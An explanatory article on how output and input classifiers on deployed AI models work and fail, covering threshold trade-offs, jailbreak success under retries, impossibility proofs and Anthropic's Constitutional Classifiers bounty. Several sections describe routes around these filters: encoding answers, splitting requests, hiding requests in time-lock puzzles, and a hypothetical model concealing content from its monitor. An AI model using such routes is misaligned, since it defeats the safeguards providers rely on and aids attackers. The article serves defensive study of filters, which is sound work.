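# Output classifiers on deployed AI models: how they fail and how much harmful output still gets through

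## What an output classifier does and the two errors it makes

An output classifier is an automated model that reads what another AI model writes and blocks text that looks harmful. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, often run one alongside an input classifier, which checks the user's request in the same way. They use these filters because a model that can help a vaccine researcher or a security engineer can also help someone planning an attack, a problem known as dual use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of the company's most capable models, acknowledges that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that users can sometimes trick them. Classifiers also block a good deal of harmless work. Much of the difficulty in running them is that a company can usually reduce one of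 these errors only by accepting more of the other.

### One request through a guarded model

Suppose a user types a chemistry question into a chatbot. The input classifier, typically a smaller language model retrained for this task, reads the whole request and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold the company chose in advance, the system blocks the request and the user sees no answer.

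If the score lies below it, the main model begins to write. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most chat products show them as they appear. The output classifier therefore cannot wait for the finished answer. In the design that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, developed at Anthropic, the filter produces a fresh score after every token. It estimates

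p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ),

the probability that the complete answer is harmful (y = 1) given only its first k tokens. As soon as that estimate passes the threshold at any k, the system cuts the answer off. It cannot take the decision back, so what counts for each answer is its highest score along the way, and one alarming sentence in a long harmless answer is enough to end it. By then some of the text may already be on the user's screen.

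According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company may avoid that last problem for users it finds suspicious by holding back the answer while it runs additional checks. This delays the answer, and if a check fails, the user sees none of it. For organisations whose data it does not retain, OpenAI screens individual cybersecurity requests, and the resulting error may still arrive in the middle of an answer.

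What the user sees after a block depends on the product. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* describes an ordinary response with a marker that the request was refused and, in most cases, the policy area that triggered the filter. The guide tells developers to discard any partial text. They can also have the system send the same request to another model, which is called fallback. For instance, a biology request that triggers the filter on Claude Fable 5 goes to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The user still gets an answer, but from a model that can give a malicious person less help. For some categories, Anthropic recommends leaving the refusal in place without fallback.

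A filter blocking an output is different from the model itself refusing, although a user may not notice the difference. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes the two for developers, explaining that the model's own refusals arrive as normal text with no marker. A published "refusal rate" could count either or both, so readers need to know which.

In the last stage, providers review past traffic for patterns of misuse, which can reveal exchanges that passed both filters. By then the user has the answer, so this stage can limit what the user does next but cannot undo the leak.

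### Why training the model is not enough

Claude and ChatGPT are already trained to decline dangerous requests, but this training only produces a tendency to refuse, which unusual prompts can overcome. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Sharma and colleagues ran an automated test with jailbreak attempts on chemical-weapons topics that they had kept out of the classifiers' training. The model alone refused 14% of the attempts, while the model with classifiers refused over 95%. Anthropic built both the classifiers and the test, and a fixed set of attempts is easier to stop than a person who adapts, so the 95% figure doesn't predict how well the system would stop a determined attacker.

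Refusal training has improved since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (These figures aren't comparable with the 14% from Anthropic's tests, which used a different set of requests.) Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and OpenAI believes it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore keeps classifiers and after-the-fact detection in place.

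There are practical reasons too. A company can retrain a filter without touching the main model. Sharma and colleagues train theirs on artificial examples, which a language model writes from a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics that they call a constitution. When a new danger appears, the company edits the list and generates new examples. A filter also gives the attacker a second thing to fool. The request must persuade the main model to comply, and the answer must then look innocent to a separate model that reads it as it comes out. One obvious response is to agree on a code with the main model, and so the input classifier has training to block requests that try to set one up. (Newer filters judge the answer together with the request, and some use the main model's own internal signals.)

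In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies says that more capable models resist jailbreaks somewhat better, but that the large gains have come where companies worked to achieve them, for example by adding separate classifiers. He recalls that people once expected models to become clever enough to see through jailbreaks on their own. His team has not seen evidence that this is the main source of progress.

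### The threshold and its two errors

A filter makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless exchange and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Residual leakage, the harmful output that reaches users after all the filters have run, matters most for safety.

Lowering the threshold makes the filter block more exchanges, so it misses fewer harmful ones but stops more harmless ones. Raising it does the reverse. At any given threshold, the rarer harmful requests are, the more harmless exchanges the filter blocks for each harmful one it stops.

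Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter flags 95% of the harmful exchanges and 0.05% of the harmless ones. Each day it catches 95 harmful exchanges, misses 5, and flags about 5,000 harmless ones. That is more than fifty false alarms for every harmful exchange it catches, so a reviewer who opened a flagged exchange at random would find a harmful one less than 2% of the time. A filter this accurate still produces mostly false alarms because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1.

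The table adds two other settings for the same service, also invented.

| Threshold | Harmful caught | Harmful leaked | Harmless blocked | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (99.995% of harmless traffic passes) | 80 | 20 | about 500 | 1 in 7 |
| Middle (99.95% passes) | 95 | 5 | about 5,000 | 1 in 54 |
| Low (99.5% passes) | 99 | 1 | about 50,000 | 1 in 506 |

Lowering the threshold from the high setting to the middle one stops 15 more harmful answers but adds 4,500 false alarms, or 300 for each extra answer stopped. Lowering it again to the low setting stops 4 more but adds 45,000 false alarms, or more than 11,000 for each. The exact figures don't matter, but the pattern is typical of classifiers. Catching the last few harmful exchanges causes the most false alarms per catch because those exchanges most resemble ordinary work. A provider setting the threshold must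 therefore judge how much inconvenience to accept to prevent one missed answer. For its most capable models, Anthropic has deliberately blocked requests that it knows are probably benign.

The 0.05% in the example matches a flag rate measured on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a filter run on live Claude traffic for a month from December 2025 flagged 0.05% of queries. That rate includes both true and false alarms. If harmful requests are as rare as in the example, it is close to the false-alarm rate, since 5,000 of 5,095 flags would be false.

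A provider can calculate the flag rate from its own logs, because its own system raises each flag. It can't count misses this way, because nothing in the logs marks them. Estimates of the miss rate therefore come from test sets, where someone has labelled the harmful items beforehand, and from red-teaming, in which people with permission try to break the system. The true number of harmful requests, the 100 in the example, is also unknown. Residual leakage is that number multiplied by the miss rate, so it depends on two estimates. The difference between measuring flags and measuring misses is reflected in how engineers set the threshold. For several of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues first fixed a tolerable level of false alarms, choosing a threshold at which the filter would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through.

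A classifier that distinguishes harmful exchanges from harmless ones more accurately can reduce false alarms without the matching rise in misses that comes from moving the threshold. Anthropic took roughly this approach in August 2026, when it wrote more detailed rules for Fable 5's biology filter and retrained it. In Anthropic's own tests, blocks that sent biology requests to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic was less specific about misses, writing that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

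Some errors will remain however much the classifier is retrained, though. Anthropic's account of its cybersecurity filters lists activities that both criminals and professional testers carry out, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). According to that account, the two cases differ in who is doing the work and who authorised it. The text of the exchange may be identical, and then a filter that checks only text will either block the tester or let the criminal's output through, whatever its threshold.

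The false-positive rate also depends on who defines the error. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the content is outside the filter's intended scope. If a virologist asks a legitimate question inside that scope and the filter blocks the answer, the block isn't counted, because the filter did what its designers intended. Two providers could therefore report the same rate even if one turned away far more honest researchers.

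### What retries do to a miss rate

The 5% miss rate in the example applies to a single attempt. A user who gets a refusal can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If a classifier misses 5% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 51% chance of getting through at least once in 14 attempts and a 90% chance in 45. An attacker can therefore probably get through in an afternoon, even though the filter stops 95% of attacks. Cutting the miss rate tenfold, to 0.5%, raises the number of attempts needed for even odds from 14 to 139. This is a real improvement against a person typing by hand but a small one against a program.

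Real attempts are not independent, however, so the chance that one gets through can be higher or lower than independence would imply. A filter gives the same text much the same score each time. Anthropic's guide warns developers that re-sending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal. In the extreme case, 5% of phrasings would always pass and the rest never would, so a user who repeated one phrasing fourteen times would still have only a 5% chance of getting through.

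Attackers adapt their requests from one attempt to the next. OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that changing the wording does not change whether a request is allowed. That is true of the policy, but a classifier's score can change with the wording, and jailbreaks exploit this. Attackers also learn from each refusal, so later attempts can have better odds than earlier ones. A phrasing that works once tends to keep working, so for the person who found it, the miss rate on that kind of request is close to 100% until the provider notices and repairs the gap.

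Providers try to deter attempts to get round their safeguards. OpenAI warns an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach its high-risk levels. If the requests continue, usually past seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, and says this is to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. The charge applies to the biology category but not to cybersecurity. Anthropic says it bills only where it measures few false positives, which suggests that its cybersecurity filter still blocks too many innocent users for a charge to be fair.

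An attacker who needs many harmful answers is easier to notice than one who needs a single answer. Suppose a project needs ten separate harmful answers and each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the classifier. The attacker then needs 200 attempts on average, and the provider can see the roughly 190 that are blocked. A technique that works on all ten questions removes this protection, because once the attacker has found it, every question gets through on the first or second try. People who test filters therefore care much more about techniques that work on many questions than about those that work on only one.

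### Four things that "leakage" can mean

In news reports and company documents alike, a statement that harmful output "got through" may refer to any of four quite different events.

The mildest failure is a single harmful reply. Someone gets a model to write something toxic or answer one forbidden question, and posts a screenshot. The screenshot shows that the safeguards failed once, but not whether the reply was correct or whether the person could get another.

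A more demanding standard counts a reply as harmful only if it is detailed enough to help. Cunningham and colleagues have language models draw up a marking scheme for each test question and grade the reply against it. They count a reply as harmful if it earns at least half the score of an answer from the same kind of model without safeguards. This cut-off is a convention. A reply that earns 45% of that score counts as a successful defence even though it may contain something useful, while an error might ruin the whole procedure in a reply that earns 55% and counts as a breach. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model's compliance in the Institute's own tests may not indicate risk, because the tests do not measure whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

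Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. They focus on it because it meets three conditions that they think are necessary for a model to give a malicious non-expert serious uplift, meaning help beyond what the person could already manage with other tools. The answers have to be reliable, because such a person cannot check scientific claims. The model has to help with nearly every step, because a complex process has many. The answers also have to be specific, because general knowledge is of little use in the lab. The AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

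The argument is persuasive when applied to novices but weaker for experts. Someone who already knows most of a procedure and is stuck at one step needs only one good answer, and a narrow jailbreak can supply it. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks accounts for this. Breadth raises a jailbreak's rating, but so can a single output that is severe enough, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

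The most serious meaning is real-world harm from an attack that someone carries out with the model's help. No filter statistic measures this directly. The draft scale is meant to get closer by rating a jailbreak on what it adds to the tools attackers already have, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic illustrates the first of these with Log4Shell, a notorious software vulnerability from December 2021. If a user had tricked a model into finding it then, before any other tool could, that would have been serious. Doing the same today gets the lowest rating, zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. A count of harmful replies would treat the two cases alike because the output is the same, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

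### Which subjects the filters cover

Providers build their strongest filters for a few subjects where a single successful misuse could hurt a great many people. Sharma and colleagues worked on filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI says its additional checks cover biological and cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's guide lists filter categories for cybersecurity and biology first, then two with a more commercial purpose (help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's private reasoning) and a general one for everything else in its usage policy.

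Most of what people ordinarily mean by harmful content falls outside the subjects these classifiers target. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, do not cover wallet theft, general financial crime, or fraud and scams that involve no malware. Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects, and Anthropic does not consider all of them harmful. Protection outside the targeted subjects tends to be weaker, and testers have measured the difference in at least one case. Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, and about ten minutes on other categories of harm. He calls attack time a rough measure, but a thirtyfold difference is hard to attribute to noise. It explains why a model can have a strong record in its maker's safety documents and still appear in embarrassing screenshots soon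 after release.

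## Up to 2024: the first content filters and the theoretical limits on them

The first filters for language models dealt with insults, threats and sexual content. These everyday harms now tend to get weaker safeguards than harms involving biology or cybersecurity. The designers took the approach from websites, where software had long helped moderators sort comments. The filters worked reasonably well on text like their training data, but often much less well on other text. By 2023 some computer scientists were also arguing that no filter could be complete, however well trained.

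### From comment sections to chatbots

Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, is typical of the filters websites used. A site sends it a comment and receives a toxicity score, where "toxic" roughly means rude enough to make people leave the discussion. OpenAI needed broader coverage for its language models. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier behind the company's moderation endpoint, a service that scores text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI built the classifier by retraining a small GPT model, largely on text that people had labelled. By late 2024 a newer version also scored images, according to *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024).

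Harmful examples were hard to find. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, so someone reading at random would have to read about 250,000 prompts to collect 100. OpenAI therefore used its current model to help choose what people should label next. The chosen texts were a mix of random ones, ones with high scores, and ones with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. About 40% of the texts chosen this way contained something undesired, against 3.4% of a random sample. However, if the model confidently scores a harmful text as harmless, that text can reach a human labeller only through the random portion, where harmful examples are rare.

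Markov and colleagues scored the filters by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter catches. Each threshold gives one pair of values, the pairs form a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect filter. On a test set that used OpenAI's own categories, OpenAI's filter scored 0.80 for hate and Perspective scored 0.69. On Jigsaw's collection of comments, Perspective scored 0.98 for toxicity and OpenAI's filter scored 0.93, although the categories matched only approximately. Each tool outscored the other on the test set whose definitions were closer to its own. Because the score covers all thresholds, a company can't use it to work out how much harmful text will get through at the one threshold it uses.

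In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a filter that anyone could download and adapt. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Llama Guard* that existing moderation tools suited chatbots poorly because they applied a fixed policy, ran on small models and did not distinguish a user's words from a chatbot's. In one of their examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Only the answer is harmful, so Llama Guard judges requests and answers as separate tasks.

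Llama Guard is a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2. Operators write the policy into the model's input, so they can change the policy without retraining. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories that the text violates. The probability it gives to the first word serves as the score. To train it, Meta took user prompts from a dataset that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness, had one of its own models write answers, and asked its red team to label both. This produced 13,997 prompts with answers. Inan and colleagues report that the filter matched or beat existing tools on two public test sets. But its training data had little to do with the catastrophic risks that later classifiers target. Only 166 of the prompts fell into the category for illegal weapons, which covered guns and explosives as well as chemical and biological agents.

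### Where the early filters failed

The most basic problem was that the training text didn't resemble the text the filter had to classify in use. Public datasets mostly contained short passages from sources such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while the prompts OpenAI received were usually much longer. Markov and colleagues trained the same kind of model on three increasingly large datasets and tested each version on real traffic.

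| Training data | Hate | Violence | Harassment | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Plus 69,000 artificial examples | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled examples of real traffic | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve. For self-harm, a filter trained on public data was close to useless, and most of the improvement came from training on real traffic. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap in *ToxicChat*, where models trained on existing toxicity datasets did poorly on real questions collected from an open-source chatbot's users. A company launching a new product has no traffic of its own to learn from, so its filter is likely to be weakest at the start.

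Filters also learned accidental patterns. OpenAI's testers found that a "#" symbol raised the hate score, probably because many hateful training examples were tweets. An early version rated the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. OpenAI reduced such errors by adding artificial examples that put the same words in harmless sentences, but it could not eliminate them. The filter also performed poorly on misspelled words, a more serious problem because users can misspell on purpose.

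Some errors came from disagreement about what counts as harmful. OpenAI's rules treat "I will kill you" as violent, though a novelist might reasonably want the line. Llama Guard's policy on self-harm is stricter than many people would expect. If a user expresses an intent to self-harm, any answer without links to health resources counts as unsafe, even an entirely supportive one. A developer with a different policy would count some of those blocks as false positives. A classifier's score on another company's test set therefore partly measures how closely the two companies' definitions of harm match.

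There was little early evidence on languages other than English. About 5% of OpenAI's training examples were in other languages, and Markov and colleagues say they had not rigorously tested performance on them. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) later sent harmful requests to six models in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. Even without a jailbreak, the smallest Llama model gave unsafe answers to 6% of one set of requests in English and 54% in Bengali, so an output filter would have had nine times as many unsafe answers to catch in Bengali.

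Atil and colleagues trained a small classifier on answers from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, to plain harmful requests, and tested it on other answers. GPT-4o supplied the labels, and native speakers checked samples in nine of the ten languages. The researchers scored the classifier with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On answers drawn out by jailbreaks, the best versions reached 0.87 to 0.89. On other models' answers to plain requests, the best reached only 0.68. It still caught 89% of the bad answers, but only 55% of the answers it flagged were bad. Bad answers were much rarer in that set, which by itself lowers precision, so the lower score doesn't prove that the classifier had become worse at telling answers apart. On answers to one kind of jailbreak, it did better in Telugu, Bengali and Swahili, even though these languages have less training data.

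In the same experiment, the researchers gave the classifier extra information alongside each answer, such as the user's request or an estimate of the answer's emotional tone. Only the request improved results reliably across the versions they tested. A filter that sees only the answer can't tell whether "yes, twice a day" refers to vitamins or to something dangerous.

### When the attacker adapts

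Attackers search deliberately for the weaknesses that ordinary users run into by accident. Researchers began studying such attacks on image classifiers around 2013, when they found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. They proposed many defences, which typically withstood the attacks their designers tried but failed against new attacks designed specifically to beat them. In his dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) found that training an image classifier to resist altered pictures more strongly made it less accurate on ordinary ones. He treats jailbreaks of language models as a related problem.

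Experiments by Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, show the same pattern in language models. They gave Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training and tested it with 100 harmful requests. The training cut the success rate of an attack that used one fixed template from 63% to 5%. It had almost no effect on two attacks that kept revising their wording, whose success rates went from 99% to 100% and from 99% to 94%. The first test alone would have made the training look successful. This defence changed the model itself rather than adding a filter, but testing only against old attacks can make either kind of defence look more effective than it is.

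Yeo and colleagues also tested OpenAI's moderation service on both the input and the output of a small Llama model, and in a separate test used Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's filter. An automated attacker rewrote each request in up to three rounds of fifteen parallel attempts, and one fully harmful answer counted as a success. The attacker succeeded on 88% of requests without filters and on more than half with either filter. OpenAI's filter also made the system refuse many more harmless questions that sounded alarming. The researchers were promoting a rival defence, and these were general-purpose filters on a weakly protected model, so the result is weak evidence about a specialised filter for one subject. It does suggest that a standard moderation filter adds limited protection against an automated attack.

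### Can a filter judge meaning at all?

Better data might fix many of these failures, but *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three separate arguments that some would remain because of what judging a text's content involves.

The argument starts from the fact that language models write computer programs, and a filter may need to decide whether a program is harmful. Suppose a filter always got this right. For any calculation Q, someone could write a program that runs Q and then deletes the user's files. This program does harm only if Q eventually finishes. The perfect filter could therefore tell whether any given calculation finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case, so the perfect filter cannot exist. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this reasoning to show that every non-trivial question about what programs do is undecidable,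 meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program.

The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers, but they point out that detecting malicious software is hard in practice too. Even for idealised computers, the proof rules out only a filter that is right about every possible program. A filter could still be right about nearly all the programs people actually write. It could also stop every harmful program by blocking any program it can't verify as safe, though this would produce false positives.

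Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a model can rewrite its answers in any code that the user describes, and the user can decode them. A forbidden text is still forbidden in code, since the user recovers the same information. Now consider a harmless-looking answer x. For some forbidden text y of limited length, there is a code g such that

g(y) = x.

A filter that checks only an answer x, without information about which codes the user has, cannot rule out that x is a forbidden text y in code. To be certain of blocking every forbidden text, it would have to block x and, for the same reason, every other answer. It must therefore either permit all answers or block all of them.

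The logic is sound, but the standard is extreme because it treats an answer as suspect if any code could connect it to something harmful. A bread recipe could be a weapon recipe in code, but the user would have had to choose that code without knowing what either text would say. Practical codes usually produce strange-looking text, which a filter can block. Models also make mistakes when they apply complicated codes, although they make fewer with tools for running programs. Glukhov and colleagues note that the proof doesn't cover a filter that sees the request and the answer together. Such a filter can look for the instructions that set up the code, as Anthropic later trained its input classifier to do.

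The argument with the most practical force is that users can assemble harmful output from harmless pieces. Malicious software, for example, consists of functions that ordinary programs also use, so a user can request each function in a separate conversation and combine them afterwards. A filter that judges one conversation at a time can't detect this even if it classifies every answer correctly, so more accurate classification doesn't solve the problem.

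The method requires the user to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, and Glukhov and colleagues grant that this is often a strong assumption. In their extreme example, a model that will print letters of the alphabet technically supplies the pieces of any forbidden text, but only someone who already knows the text could assemble them. The method therefore helps a skilled attacker much more than a novice, unless the model will also explain the overall structure. A provider can respond with account monitoring, which looks across a user's conversations.

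### Hiding a request behind a puzzle

A filter that reads every message has to use little compute, so it is usually a smaller model than the one it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show how this difference in size could defeat an input filter.

Their main proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set and slow to solve. The person setting it multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, picks a random number r, and asks for the remainder when r raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by n:

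r^(2ᵗ) mod n.

Cryptographers believe that someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square it t times in a row, and that extra computers don't speed this up. Someone who knows the primes can first reduce the exponent to a far smaller number and finish quickly. The setter chooses t so that the model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, so that it looks like random digits. To disguise the digits, the attacker uses a program that writes harmless prompts by choosing words partly at random. The attacker gives this program the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of random numbers, and it writes an ordinary-looking prompt. The guarded model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter can't solve the puzzle, so it can't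 distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. It must either let such prompts through or block harmless ones as well.

The weakness of this argument is that Ball and colleagues prove only that a guarded model which behaves this way can exist, not that any company's chatbot is one. Nothing about an ordinary chatbot would make it search a user's word choices for hidden digits, and to solve the puzzle it would have to square huge numbers repeatedly without a mistake. The researchers concede that the behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed theoretical. That precedent is a good reason to take the construction seriously, but it gives no estimate of how likely this failure is.

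Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters that holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model, but the proof needs a stronger assumption about harm. In it, a malicious model hides puzzles in its answers, and an answer counts as harmful because of what its puzzle contains, which neither the model nor the filter can check. This assumption might fit a business plan whose damage appears only years later. It fits weapons instructions badly, because a novice has to be able to read and follow them, and a classifier can usually read what a novice can. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

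They conclude that safety cannot come from filters that are outside the model and have no access to its internal workings. This follows from their assumptions as a claim about guarantees against every possible model, but it doesn't establish how many attacks a filter stops on the models companies run. It also doesn't apply directly to filters that use the guarded model's internal signals, which providers adopted later.

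### Raising the cost of an attack

The usual reply to all these proofs is that a filter doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Locks and passwords can fail too, but people use them because they make a break-in slower, riskier or more expensive. Glukhov and colleagues largely accept this, agreeing that machine-learning filters can make safeguards harder to bypass. They want providers to treat the remaining risk as a security problem by limiting access and monitoring users.

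One of their own worst cases shows how much the effort required can matter. They point out that even if a filter permits only two different answers, a user could in principle have the model spell out a forbidden text one binary digit at a time, with one answer standing for 0 and the other for 1. The proof is correct, so the filter has failed in theory. But at eight digits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 separate conversations. Few people would have the patience to do that by hand, and a program that did it would be easy to detect.

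This reply works only if getting past the filter takes a lot of effort. In the tests by Yeo and colleagues, it took little: an automated attacker needed at most 45 attempts per request to get past a standard moderation filter more than half the time. The effort can also fall sharply once someone finds a method and shares it. Precision, recall and F1 do not measure this effort, so someone has to try to break the filter and record how much work it takes, as Anthropic did when it tested its Constitutional Classifiers.

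## January to May 2025: Constitutional Classifiers and their first deployment

Anthropic published its Constitutional Classifiers method in January 2025 and used filters of this kind to guard a new commercial model, Claude Opus 4, in May. By then, outside testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break earlier versions. Those versions covered different subjects and blocked very different amounts of harmless traffic, so a good result for one is only weak evidence about another.

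### How the filters learn what to block

The constitution lists permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language. In the chemical-weapons version that Sharma and colleagues published, the forbidden topics cover obtaining, making and using the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. The much longer permitted list includes school chemistry and cleaning products, but also some plainly harmful requests that don't involve chemistry, such as forging an ID or writing ransomware. This filter is supposed to leave those to other safeguards. Adding training examples from the permitted list improved the detection of jailbreaks by more than 40%, probably because a filter that recognises harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold without raising too many false alarms.

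The researchers turn the list into training data with a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to help with any request, including dangerous ones. The model writes requests on every topic on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the filter is trained on the same content in many forms. Contractors supply more harmless requests. This method avoids the shortage of harmful examples that OpenAI faced when it searched real traffic for them. But the examples cover only the kinds of attack that the researchers anticipated or their models generated.

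The researchers train two filters on this data. The input classifier receives the whole request inside a fixed set of instructions and predicts the next word of a verdict, much as a chatbot predicts the next word of an answer. The output classifier has to give a score after every token, so it has an extra layer that converts its internal state into a probability. Training minimises

L = λ·L_text + Σₖ L_class(y, pₖ),

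where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₖ is the filter's estimate after k tokens. L_class is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the truth. L_text is the usual penalty for predicting text badly, which helps to stop the model from fitting the examples too narrowly, and λ sets its weight.

A live filter acts on the highest token score so far. Training on that score alone can be unstable because only one token in each answer affects the learning. Sharma and colleagues therefore began by training on every token's score and gradually moved to the highest score. They also found that the input classifier's design was more accurate for judging outputs, but they kept the less accurate design for the output classifier because it made showing users an answer as the model writes it simpler.

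In the last step, the researchers tried many pairs of thresholds for the two filters and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. For example, the filters could raise the refusal rate for longer conversations in one public chatbot dataset by at most 0.5 percentage points.

### The private bounty

The first large human test used a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran the test through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if it earned at least half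 the score of a typical answer from a helpful-only model.

The best estimate of the total effort is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers calculated it from usage logs and adjusted it using participants' reports of their hours, which may be exaggerated.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. One report had at first seemed to answer all ten, but engineers had connected the output classifier incorrectly, so users could receive up to 128 more tokens after it flagged an answer. The classifier had correctly detected the harmful text, so a test of the classifier alone would have missed this failure.

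In most of the best reports, participants took advantage of the marking. Some reworded a question until it looked harmless, while others drew out very long answers that gained marks through their length. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. That is plausible, but it also means the scores were an unreliable measure of harm, and the researchers accept that the marking could have been too generous or too strict.

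The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The results partly support him. Participants answered the easiest question in more than 30 reports and the hardest in four, so the protection depended heavily on the question.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to explain why partial success worries them less. Suppose a weapons project has many steps and a novice completes each one 95% of the time with detailed help, but only 50% of the time with partial help. They assume, from their best participant's results, that an attacker facing the filters gets detailed help on 60% of steps and partial help on the rest. The chance of completing one step is then

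0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, without the filters and 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%, with them. The filters make success tens of thousands of times less likely. But for someone who needs help with a single step, they reduce the chance of success only from 95% to 77%. The calculation also assumes that steps are independent and mistakes can't be repaired. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real novices could recover from some errors by asking again, so the filters would probably reduce the danger by less than the calculation suggests.

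### Why the refusal rate matters

The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website, a rate that would make a general-purpose chatbot impossible to sell. Blocking so much made attacks easier to catch, so the prototype's record doesn't show that a usable filter would have done as well.

Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version by lengthening the list of permitted topics, adjusting the thresholds and using a smaller model for the classifiers. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Sharma and colleagues note that this increase was too small to be statistically significant. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

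Some of the drop from 44% to 0.38% came from covering fewer subjects, because the filter with the 0.38% rate covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. An average over all traffic also understates the effect on people who ask about chemistry. The narrower filters blocked an extra 3.4% of requests in chemistry conversations and wrongly blocked 26% of a set of very hard chemistry questions.

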